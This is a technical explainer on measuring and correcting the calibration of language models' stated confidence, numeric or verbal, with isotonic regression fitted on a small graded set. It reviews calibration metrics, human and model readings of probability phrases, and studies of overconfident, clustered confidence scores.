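# Calibrating the stated confidence of language models with isotonic regression on a small labelled set

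## Stated confidence, correctness and calibration

A large language model can state how likely its answer is to be correct, either as a number ("90%") or as a phrase ("almost certain"). Researchers call this stated or verbalised confidence, and it seldom matches the share of answers that turn out to be right. One remedy is to correct the stated confidence afterwards, without changing the model. Someone grades a few dozen to a few hundred of the model's answers and uses the results to fit a function that converts stated confidence into a realistic probability. Isotonic regression is a standard statistical method for fitting this function. It assumes only that the chance of being right never falls as stated confidence rises.

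### A confidence that arrives as text

Suppose an insurance office asks a model whether a policy covers damage from a burst pipe, and the model answers yes, adding "90% confident". Whether a clerk should pass the answer on or spend ten minutes checking the policy depends on how often the model is right when it states 90%. The reply doesn't show this, but the office's records might. If the office has graded 60 earlier answers with the same stated confidence and 45 were right, the clerk should read the next "90%" as about 75%.

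Many users see only a language model's text. The model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its output, but the companies that run the leading models often withhold these probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must drop the request for token probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents how to reach Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the same request as "ignored" and the matching response field as "always empty". In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer on Google's forum reported that two recent Gemini models returned no token probabilities, although an older one had.

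Users also cannot look up how far to trust a model's stated confidence, so they have to measure its calibration themselves. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public technical reports of nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

Stated confidence is one of several confidence signals a language model's user can obtain. Where a provider releases token probabilities, the user can multiply those of the answer's tokens to get a probability for the whole answer. With only a text interface, the user can ask the same question several times and take the vote share of the most common answer as the confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists this among the black-box approaches, but it requires several runs of the model instead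 of one. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, therefore slightly overstates the case in calling stated confidence the only confidence signal that a bare text interface offers. Researchers still disagree about which signal is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes earlier comparisons that reached different conclusions, and finds that the best signal can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same.

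### What it means to be calibrated

Write $c$ for the stated confidence, rescaled so that 90% becomes 0.9, and $y$ for the correctness label, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A third symbol, $s$, can stand for any score between 0 and 1 that someone proposes as the probability of a right answer. It may be $c$ itself or the output of a correction. The score is calibrated if

$$P(y = 1 \mid s = p) = p$$

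for every value $p$ that the score takes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the paper from which much of the current vocabulary comes, give the plain version: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The definition concerns groups of answers. It does not tell anyone which 20 are wrong.

Perfect calibration cannot be achieved in practice. For a score that varies continuously, one cannot even compute the left-hand side from a finite sample, because hardly any two answers share a score. Stated confidence is easier to handle. The models in Shen's study used about twenty distinct values each on average, so one can count the right and wrong answers at each value, provided each has enough answers.

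A grader must assign the label $y$. This is routine for questions with a definite answer, where the grader can compare the response with a reference answer, run a program against its tests, or verify a mathematical result. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge that researchers have not yet settled what "correct" should mean for an essay or a long summary, and a calibration figure for such text is only as reliable as the yes-or-no rule used to grade it.

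Models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, therefore distinguish the chance that a given response is correct from the model's expected accuracy on the question, meaning the share of its answers that would be right if the question were repeated indefinitely. If that share is 0.7, a score of 0.7 describes the model's ability exactly, but its expected squared error against the label of a single response is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, all of it due to the randomness of the response. A correction that learns from single graded answers estimates the chance that the given response is correct.

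### Measuring the gap

Suppose the insurance office has 100 graded answers. Sixty had a stated confidence of 90%, and 45 of those were correct. The other 40 had a stated confidence of 70%, and 20 of those were correct.

A reliability diagram groups answers with similar scores into bins and plots each bin's accuracy (vertical axis) against its average score (horizontal axis). Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, overconfident ones below it and underconfident ones above. The office's two points, at (0.9, 0.75) and (0.7, 0.5), both fall below. This is usual for language models, whose stated confidence clusters near the top of the range regardless of accuracy, as *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, so it helps to print the counts beside the points.

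The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $N$ answers in $M$ bins, where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ answers with accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_m$ and average score $\mathrm{conf}_m$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

The office's gap is 0.15 for the 60 answers given at 90% confidence and 0.20 for the 40 given at 70%, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.17.

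The result depends on how one draws the bins, and small samples bias it.

The Brier score needs no bins. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it at the US Weather Bureau for judging weather forecasts. For right-or-wrong outcomes it is the mean squared difference between score and label:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - y_i)^2.$$

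At a stated confidence of 0.9, the squared error is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 0.7, it is 0.09 for a right answer and 0.49 for a wrong one. The office's score is therefore (45 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 20 × 0.09 + 20 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.242.

A lower Brier score is better. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the forecaster states $p$, the expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which equals $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The second term does not depend on $p$, and the first is zero only when $p = q$, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true chance. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

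Log loss, which machine-learning papers also call negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy, is another proper scoring rule. It charges the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

$$\mathrm{LL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \ln s_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-s_i)\bigr].$$

At a stated confidence of 0.9, the log loss is 0.105 for a right answer and 2.303 for a wrong one, about 22 times as much. The average log loss over the office's 100 answers is 0.705.

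Log loss penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. One wrong answer at a stated confidence of 100% makes log loss infinite, and models do state 100%, so anyone using it on raw stated confidence has to cap the values first, for instance at 0.99.

### Calibration is not discrimination

Of the office's 100 graded answers, 65 were right. A base-rate predictor ignores the model's stated confidence and gives every answer a probability equal to the overall accuracy on the graded answers, here 0.65. It is perfectly calibrated by the definition above, but it can't help the clerk decide which answers to check because it gives them all the same probability.

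What it lacks is discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). If $s^{+}$ is the score of a randomly chosen right answer and $s^{-}$ that of a randomly chosen wrong one,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^{+} = s^{-}).$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The office's data contain 65 × 35 = 2,275 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 900 pairs, and the two tie in 1,075. Counting each tie as half gives (900 + 537.5) / 2,275 = 0.632. The table compares the raw stated confidences with the base-rate predictor and with a simple correction that replaces 90% with 75% and 70% with 50%.

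| Score given to each answer | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (0.9 or 0.7) | 0.17 | 0.2420 | 0.705 | 0.632 |
| Base-rate predictor (always 0.65) | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.647 | 0.500 |
| Corrected confidence (0.75 or 0.5) | 0 | 0.2125 | 0.615 | 0.632 |

The raw stated confidences contain information about which answers are correct, but they are so inflated that they do worse on the Brier score and log loss than always forecasting the base rate. Isotonic regression corrects the inflation and recovers that information. Only these two proper scoring rules show the full improvement. ECE does not distinguish the corrected scores from the base rate, and AUROC is the same before and after correction because the order of the answers does not change.

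A model's stated confidence can be fairly well calibrated and still barely distinguish correct answers from errors. Shen tested Gemma3-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, on grade-school science questions. It answered 89.2% correctly, and its raw stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.068, but the AUROC was 0.509. Someone who looked only at the ECE could think the confidence was useful for flagging errors, when it identified them only about as well as chance. Shen writes that calibration "supplies semantics, not discrimination", meaning that it makes the confidence number interpretable but does not help separate right answers from wrong ones.

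### Training the model or correcting its statements

An alternative to correcting a model's stated confidence afterwards is to train the model until its own statements are calibrated. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, were by their own account the first to show a model doing this about its own answers in natural language. They tested OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on arithmetic questions that ranged from easy to nearly impossible for it. For each type of question, they sampled 100 examples, measured how often GPT-3 was right, and used that share as the target confidence for every question of the type. They then fine-tuned the model (continued its training) on about 10,000 such examples so that, after its answer, it would write a percentage such as "61%" or, in another version, one of five words expressing its confidence. They acknowledged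 that the targets were crude, since "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low confidence because most two-digit multiplications were hard for GPT-3.

The model was fine-tuned on addition and subtraction and tested on other kinds of question, with mixed results. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime below 208, its Brier score was 0.220, against 0.341 for a constant forecast carried over from the training questions. This gain is substantial because median accuracy was 65% on these questions and 21% in training, so the model had to raise its confidence on unfamiliar questions. On multiplication and division, the model scored 0.155 and the constant forecast 0.153, but the constant forecast had less than half the model's binned calibration error. The paper fairly describes the model as "moderately calibrated".

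Lin and colleagues (2022) credit Gwern Branwen with getting GPT-3 to express uncertainty about trivia questions in 2020, through prompts alone. Also in 2022, Mielke and colleagues used a separate predictor of correctness to steer how confident a dialogue system sounded. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, trace the field to these two papers and count 53 relevant publications from 2022 on. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a training method called CalibSFT. In one test, on questions like those in training, CalibSFT cut ECE from 17.6% to 9.7%. Confidence in that test was the average of the scores stated in the sampled responses that gave the most common answer.

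Training requires the ability to change the model's weights, and Lin and colleagues needed thousands of examples. But the insurance office can use the model only through a chat window and has perhaps an afternoon to grade answers.

### The procedure in five steps

With those means the office can still correct the model's statements from outside:

1. Elicit. Put a set of questions to the model with one fixed prompt, and record each answer with its stated confidence. Shen asked for an option letter and a whole number in a single reply. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) also tries prompts that ask for two candidate answers with a probability each, or for probabilities over all candidates that sum to 1.
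2. Grade. Mark each answer right or wrong, which yields pairs $(c_i, y_i)$.
3. Fit. Use one part of the pairs, the labelled set, to find a non-decreasing function $g$ from stated confidence to the probability of being right. This function is the calibration map, and isotonic regression computes it.
4. Check. Apply $g$ to the remaining pairs, the test set, draw the reliability diagram, and compare the Brier score or log loss with those of the raw statements and of the base-rate predictor.
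5. Apply. For each new answer, replace $c$ with $g(c)$ and act on the result, for example by sending the answer to a person when the corrected probability falls below a threshold.

The labelled set and the test set must not share any questions. In the table above, the corrected scores have an ECE of exactly zero because the correction was fitted and checked on the same 100 answers. The ECE would have been zero even if the accuracies of 75% and 50% had been flukes. Guo and colleagues likewise require held-out data for every calibration method they review, and assume that those data come from the same distribution as the test questions. Shen kept 200 questions per task for fitting and evaluated each map once, on 1,271 other science questions and on 617 from a second benchmark. An office with only 150 graded answers has a harder choice, since every answer it saves for the check is one fewer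 for the fit.

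## Turning verbal labels into numbers

The five steps above treat stated confidence as a number, but models often express it in words such as "likely" or "almost certain". Each phrase needs a numerical value before it can be used in a Brier score or plotted on a reliability diagram. Traditionally, these values come from a lookup table, which researchers build by asking many people what probability each phrase suggests to them and averaging the replies.

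### What people mean by "likely"

Psychologists compiled tables of the probabilities people assign to verbal phrases long before language models existed. Lichtenstein and Newman collected estimates for 41 phrases from 188 people in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities* (1967). Fagen-Ulmschneider asked 123 people, mostly undergraduates, about 17 phrases in *Perception of Probability Words* (2019). Kucharski released more than 5,000 people's replies to an online quiz on 19 phrases in *CAPphrase* (2026), and Thimons computed the summary figures in *Tidy Tuesday* (2026). The table gives median replies from the two recent surveys, in percent, with the spread in brackets.

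| Phrase | 123 people: median (middle 50%) | 5,174 people: median (middle 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95 (90–98) | 95 (90–99) |
| Highly likely | 90 (80–95) | 90 (75–95) |
| Likely | 70 (65–75) | 75 (60–85) |
| Probable | 70 (60–75) | 75 (60–85) |
| Realistic possibility | not asked | 60 (25–80) |
| About even | 50 (50–50) | 50 (50–50) |
| Unlikely | 20 (10–30) | 20 (5–30) |
| Improbable | 10 (5–22.5) | 10 (1–30) |
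| Almost no chance | 2 (1–5) | 2 (1–10) |

The medians agree to within five points, but individual replies vary a good deal, most of all for "realistic possibility". In British intelligence work the phrase officially means a 40–50% chance, as Kucharski notes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, yet at least a tenth of the people in the quiz put it at 25% or lower and at least a tenth at 80% or higher.

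Even "likely" has no settled numerical value. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, pooled several older studies into a lookup table of 115 phrases, which puts "likely" at 65.5%. Lichtenstein and Newman's participants had put it at 72% on average. In a 1982 study by Beyth-Marom, the middle half of the replies ran from 55% to 85%. That study was one of the few that could separate variation within each person's answers from variation between people. Jaffe-Katz, Budescu and Wallsten (1989) report that, in those studies, each person was fairly consistent but people differed a lot from one another. A bigger survey therefore gives a more precise average, but not one that is closer to what a particular reader understands by the word.

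The values people give to opposite phrases don't generally add up to 100% either. Lichtenstein and Newman's subjects put "quite likely" at 79% and "quite unlikely" at 11%, which add up to 90%. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989), found the same tendency for positive expressions to lie closer to 50% than their negative counterparts, except for those built on the word "chance". In the table above, "probable" and "improbable" add up to only 80% or 85%. Filling in the lower half of a lookup table by subtracting the upper half from 100% would therefore usually make the lower values too high.

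### How language models read the same words

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested eleven expressions on 19 models, from small open ones such as Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model converted each expression, shown alone rather than in a sentence, into a whole number from 0 to 100 ten times. The researchers compared the averages with norms that Mosteller and Youtz had drawn from 20 studies of human readers.

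The models' averages put the expressions in the same order as people's do, and the values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" were almost the same. Models gave most of the other expressions higher values than people did. The gap was largest for "possible", at about 51 for models and about 37 for people. "Likely" and "unlikely" added up to nearly 96 for the models and 85 for people, so the models' values are closer to symmetric around 50. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that the age of the human norms may explain part of that difference. In Kucharski's new data, the means for the two words add up to 91.6, which closes more than half of the gap, although "probable" and "improbable" still add up to only about 85.

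A second experiment tested whether each model used verbal labels consistently. The model received a number, named a phrase for it, and in a separate query turned that phrase back into a number. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Four small models (GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen 14B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) missed by more than 25, the expected error of a model that answers "50" every time. Asking for an explanation with the number made most models' answers steadier but increased the differences between models. When asked to explain, GPT-5.4 nano sometimes put "impossible" at 50 or even 90.

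These results all came from one prompt wording and from expressions shown without a statement attached. In a real answer, the content of the statement also affects the number. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same expression a higher number when they judged the statement true.

### Why a lookup table cannot calibrate a model

Suppose the insurance office's model labels 60 answers "likely" and 33 of them are right. The correct probability for the model's "likely" is then about 55%. A survey value of 70% or 75% accurately records how readers understand the word, but it would mislead the clerk about how often the model is right. Improving the survey can't fix this, because the people who took it knew nothing about this model or burst pipes.

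Asking a model what it means by "likely" can help but doesn't solve the problem, because a model can use its words consistently and still be wrong about its own accuracy. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write a list of phrases with a range of probabilities for each, and then had models pick from the list when they answered. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.37 with phrases and values from Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey to 0.26 with its own list, which is still a very large error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also did better with GPT-4o's list.

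Duan and colleagues fitted a value for each phrase to GPT-4o's right and wrong answers. On science questions, "absolutely certain" got 1.000, "I think" 0.710, "almost certain" 0.677, "very likely" 0.355 and "likely" 0.000. They read these values as the probabilities that GPT-4o's phrases convey, and contrast the 0.355 with the 0.853 that people give "very likely". That reading is doubtful because the eleven published values run from exactly 0 to exactly 1 and are all multiples of 1/31 to three decimals, which suggests that someone rescaled a much narrower range of scores to run from 0 to 1. It is also hard to believe that GPT-4o was never right when it wrote "likely". The ranking is more interesting than the values, since "I think" ranked above both "almost certain" and "very likely", which no survey of people would lead us to expect.

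### Replacing the survey value with measured accuracy

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) directly compares survey values with measured accuracies on five models that are now long out of date. Each model answered 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, and picked a verbal label for each answer from a fixed list in the prompt. One set of scores used the values from Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey. The other gave each label the accuracy of the answers that received it in four fifths of the questions. The researchers then measured the ECE on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until each fifth had been held out once. Each cell below shows the ECE with survey values, then with measured accuracies.

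| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.062 → 0.058 | 0.166 → 0.064 | 0.306 → 0.125 |
| GPT-4 | 0.051 → 0.056 | 0.148 → 0.028 | 0.241 → 0.082 |
| Claude 1 | 0.053 → 0.074 | 0.253 → 0.089 | 0.443 → 0.139 |
| Claude 2 | 0.085 → 0.060 | 0.238 → 0.049 | 0.381 → 0.099 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.179 → 0.077 | 0.071 → 0.019 | 0.376 → 0.047 |

Measured accuracy gave the lower ECE in 13 of the 15 cases, often by a wide margin. (Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average "(squared)" error, so these figures are best compared only with each other.) For GPT-4, the same survey values gave an ECE of 0.051 on trivia and 0.241 on misconceptions. The problem with a fixed table is that nobody could have known the values would suit the trivia questions without grading some answers.

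The survey values did better at ranking, however. Tian and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes as one keeps only the more confident answers, and the survey values did better in 13 of the 15 cases, mostly by a little. Measured accuracies can change the order of the phrases. The most likely explanation for their worse results is that some of the new orderings were accidents of small counts, since a phrase that the model used five times can easily rank above one that it used two hundred times.

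The method works least well for rare phrases. Tian and colleagues let a phrase keep its survey value if the model used it on fewer than $1/N$ of the $N$ questions available for fitting. Taken literally, that means fewer than one question, so only phrases the model never used kept their survey values, and a phrase with one graded answer got a probability of 0% or 100%. An office with 100 graded answers would want a much higher threshold.

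Duan and colleagues handle rare phrases with a penalty that draws similar phrases towards each other. If $c_i$ is the value of phrase $i$ and $W_{ij}$ measures how similar phrases $i$ and $j$ are, they add

$$\gamma \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,(c_i - c_j)^2$$

to the log loss that they minimize, with $\gamma = 0.005$. The idea is sound, but their measure of similarity is the overlap in three-unit sequences, which for single words must mean letters. "Likely" and "unlikely" have six different letter triples between them and share four. "Likely" and "probable" share none. The penalty thus pulls opposites together and leaves synonyms alone, and it is fortunate that $\gamma$ is small.

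### Changing the phrase instead of the number

A single number per phrase also hides disagreement among readers. Wang and colleagues use a survey of 142 radiologists in which 4.9% took "possibly" to mean 0–5% and 16.9% took it to mean 25–75%. They therefore represent each phrase by a beta distribution, which can take many shapes over the probabilities from 0 to 1. For example, "maybe" could be Beta(2, 2), which is symmetric and peaks at 0.5.

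An answer then no longer falls into one bin of the reliability diagram. It counts in every bin, in proportion to the share of its phrase's curve that lies there. With five equal bins, a "maybe" of this kind counts as 0.296 of an answer in the middle bin, 0.248 in each of the bins beside it and 0.104 in each of the outer two. If $w_{nm}$ is the weight of answer $n$ in bin $m$, the bin's accuracy is

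$$\mathrm{acc}_m = \frac{\sum_n w_{nm}\, y_n}{\sum_n w_{nm}},$$

and the ECE follows as before.

To correct a forecaster, Wang and colleagues leave the meanings of the phrases alone and change which phrase appears. They treat this as a problem of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another at the lowest total cost. Let $a_k$ be the share of answers that carry phrase $k$, and $T_{kl}$ the share of all answers that should move from phrase $k$ to phrase $l$. The cost of a move is the change in ECE that would follow from replacing every $k$ with $l$, per unit of $a_k$:

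$$C_{kl} = \frac{\mathrm{ECE}(k \to l) - \mathrm{ECE}}{a_k}.$$

The method chooses $T$ to minimize $\sum_{k,l} T_{kl} C_{kl}$, while keeping each row sum of $T$ close to $a_k$ and penalizing departures from the original mix of phrases. If 20% of the answers use "likely" and the solution moves 6% of all answers from "likely" to "maybe", 30% of the "likely" answers become "maybe".

Wang and colleagues developed the method while studying radiologists, whose chest X-ray reports they checked against CT scans of the same patients. For edema, the resulting advice was to write "may" instead of "present" or "likely", which is easier for a doctor to follow than an instruction to dictate "63%". On TruthfulQA, the method cut the ECE of GPT-4o's phrases from 0.22 to 0.10, while a simple method that replaces each group of scores with its measured accuracy cut it to 0.05. Neither method improved the ECE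 on SciQ, where it was already 0.07. The advantage Wang and colleagues claim for their method is that its output is still a phrase, not that it is more accurate.

A corrected phrase is probably the wrong output for the insurance office, because the clerk needs a number to compare with a threshold. The phrase also works only if the clerk interprets it as the people in the survey did.

### Isotonic regression needs only the order

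Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing map, so it uses only the order of the verbal labels. Coding "unlikely", "likely" and "almost certain" as 20, 70 and 95 gives each phrase the same fitted probability as coding them as 1, 2 and 3, so it doesn't matter whether readers take "likely" to mean 65% or 75%. Duan and colleagues applied isotonic regression to their phrase values for GPT-4o, and the average ECE over three sets of questions fell from 0.131 to 0.028. The first figure depends partly on an arbitrary rescaling of the scores, but the second does not, because rescaling preserves their order.

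The order of the phrases must not come from the correctness labels that the office uses for the fit. If someone sorts the phrases by their accuracy on the labelled set, no phrase is out of order, and isotonic regression returns the raw accuracies with all their noise. The surveys are a better source. People and models agree on the broad ranking, and the office can reinforce it by listing the permitted phrases in the prompt from least to most confident. The office could also ask the model for a number for each phrase, but this is a poor option for the small models that failed the round trip.

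A ranking of phrases that people accept can still fail for a particular model and task. Duan and colleagues scored GPT-4o's answers to grade-school mathematics problems with their human lookup table and got an AUROC of 0.41, which means that wrong answers tended to carry the more confident phrases. A non-decreasing map cannot reverse such a ranking and can only flatten the scores towards the base rate.

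More often, the problem is that the order of two similar labels is unclear. "Probable" is slightly above "likely" in Duan and colleagues' table but slightly below it in the means of Kucharski's data. Kucharski's respondents split almost evenly when they had to choose whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable. "Maybe" comes before "possibly" in the list that GPT-4o wrote for Wang and colleagues, but the pooled human values reverse that order.

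Phrases that readers do not distinguish, such as "likely" and "probable", should share one confidence level. Suppose the office has 40 answers marked "likely", of which 26 are right (65%), and 10 marked "probable", of which 8 are right (80%). Treated as one level, they have an accuracy of 34 out of 50, or 68%. If the office instead ranked "probable" below "likely", the accuracies would be out of order and isotonic regression would merge them at 68% anyway. If it ranked "probable" above "likely", isotonic regression would keep them separate, even though readers treat them alike and the 80% is based on only ten answers.

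It is even easier to leave ambiguous phrases out of the prompt, starting with "possible" and "realistic possibility". "Almost no chance", "unlikely", "about even", "likely" and "almost certain" make a serviceable scale because, in the larger survey, the ranges covering the middle 80% of replies for each phrase barely overlap. A short list also leaves more graded answers per phrase.

### Getting the label out of the text

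If the model chooses its confidence label from a fixed list and writes it in a separate field, a program can extract the label by matching strings. The program should match the whole field, because a search for "likely" also finds "unlikely" and a search for "certain" also finds "not certain". Labels in the model's own words are harder to work with and less stable. When Petridis and colleagues gave Gemma 4 8B the same number five times, it typically replied with about three different phrases.

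Duan and colleagues wanted natural-sounding answers, so they put the list of phrases in the prompt and asked the model for three fields: a conversational answer that uses phrases from the list, a list of the phrases used, and the final answer on its own. This avoids having to search the prose for the phrases, but it relies on the model to list them correctly. Spot-checking the list against the text takes little effort.

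A second model can extract verbal labels from existing text. Wang and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to extract pairs of diagnosis and phrase from radiology reports. "Likely pneumonia and possibly edema" contains two claims, each with its own label, and a label is useful only if it stays with the claim being graded. Extraction improved when the model first quoted the sentence it was relying on, and when it looked for many diagnoses at once rather than one at a time. The model got 97% of the pairs right for X-rays and 91% for the more detailed CT reports, when checked against about 150 reports that the researchers had annotated by hand. Errors of this size put some answers at the wrong confidence level, which makes differences in accuracy between levels harder to see.

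Some answers contain several confidence phrases about the same claim. Duan and colleagues average the phrases' values, arguing that listeners do something similar. But averaging makes the ranking of answers depend on the values assigned to the phrases as well as on the phrases' order. In their table, "almost certain" (0.92) and "possible" (0.464) average 0.692, above "likely" (0.655). If "possible" is 0.37, as in the norms that Petridis and colleagues used, the average drops to 0.645, below "likely". Using the least confident phrase attached to the final answer avoids this problem because it requires only the order.

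An answer with no confidence phrase has no obvious rank, because a plain "yes, the policy covers it" may reflect near-certainty or just a failure to hedge. The office can ask the model again for a label, or keep such answers out of the isotonic fit and measure their accuracy as a separate group. It has to apply the same rules to the labelled set and to every new answer.

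## How stated confidence departs from accuracy

Most of the scores extracted from the model's replies will probably be the same few high numbers, and they will probably drop too little on questions the model often gets wrong. How much a calibration map can correct depends on how much the scores vary.

### A few round numbers

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. The questions were 1,000 items from MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects), 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. The models each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values, and each model's three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its replies.

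| Model | Commonest value (share of replies) | Accuracy at that value | Share of top three values | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 79% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 83% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 76% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 79% | 92.1% | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 71% | 90.3% | 15 |

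Gemini 3.1 Pro claimed complete certainty on more than two thirds of the questions and was wrong on about a fifth of those.

The accuracies in the third column may be unreliable. For all six models, the gap between the most common stated confidence and the accuracy at that confidence grows by exactly four percentage points from MMLU to GSM8K, and by exactly four more from GSM8K to TruthfulQA. Real measurements are rarely so regular. GPT-5.2's reported accuracy of 78% on GSM8K is also surprisingly low for grade-school problems. The clustering is better supported, because several other research groups have found it with different models and questions.

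### Trying other scales

If models favour multiples of five, a scale with fewer numbers might suit them better. Dai and Wang repeated their test with four shorter scales, telling the models each time that the lowest number meant no confidence and the highest absolute certainty. Besides ECE, they measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using a statistic from signal detection theory called meta-d′. After rescaling all replies to run from 0 to 1, they chose a cut-off such as 0.9. If $H$ is the share of right answers with confidence above the cut-off and $F$ the share of wrong answers above it, then

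$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. If 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones exceed the cut-off, meta-d′ is 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09. A value of zero means no separation. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Scale | meta-d′ (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
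| 0–5 | 1.36 | 0.142 |
| 0–10 | 1.47 | 0.123 |
| 0–20 | 1.61 | 0.100 |
| 0–50 | 1.51 | 0.123 |
| 0–100 | 1.53 | 0.128 |

The 0–20 scale did best on both measures for every model. Dai and Wang see it as a compromise, because a very short scale cannot express small differences, while a long one has many round numbers that models can default to. A 0–20 scale has 21 steps, the same as the number of multiples of five from 0 to 100, so switching to it loses little of the precision the models were using.

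Part of the advantage may come from using a fixed cut-off, which puts the shortest scales at a disadvantage. Only a reply of 10 exceeds a cut-off of 0.9 on the 0–10 scale, whereas both 19 and 20 exceed it on the 0–20 scale. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (August 2026) instead judged scales by how accuracy rises as one discards the least confident answers. By that measure, a 0–9 scale did about as well as a wider one, although its replies took even fewer distinct values.

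Unusual ranges gave worse results. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' answers crowded closer to 100 instead of spreading over the remaining numbers, and GPT-5.2's meta-d′ fell from 1.84 to 1.38. On a scale from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave a number clearly outside the range in 21.2% of its replies. A 0–20 scale is a reasonable choice for a new prompt. It cut ECE from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.17 to 0.15 for Qwen3-30B, but it will not remove the overconfidence.

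### Too high, or no longer varying

The insurance office's two scores, 90% and 70%, were both too high, but the answers rated 90% were right more often than those rated 70%, and a calibration map keeps that difference. If the model had instead written "95%" on all 100 answers, which researchers call a saturated score, any function of that score would give every answer the same number. With 65 of the answers right, the best such number would be 65%, which is the base-rate predictor.

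In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) tested for saturation in seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. Cacioli pre-registered the study in April 2026, publishing the hypotheses and thresholds in advance. Each model answered 524 trivia questions and stated its confidence as a percentage.

The main prediction was that, on average, more than 60% of the replies would state a confidence of 95% or above. The actual average was 91.7%, with a range from 72.4% to 96.8%. Cacioli also applied a validity screen to each model, borrowed from personality testing, where psychologists discard a questionnaire if someone ticks the same box throughout. The screen splits the replies at 50% confidence and classes the score as invalid if more than 95% of them fall on one side, or if the model used fewer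 than three distinct values. Scores that pass go through further checks, such as whether at least 95% of the wrong answers still received high confidence. Cacioli had predicted that at least four of the seven models would fail the screen, and all seven did.

The split at 50% makes the screen stricter than a calibration map requires. A model that replied 60, 80 or 95 in line with its accuracy would fail the screen because every reply is above 50, even though a map could use those replies well. The seven models had a slight ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, with AUROCs from 0.527 to 0.683. But most of that ability came from the few replies below the ceiling, and the office would learn nothing about the great majority of answers.

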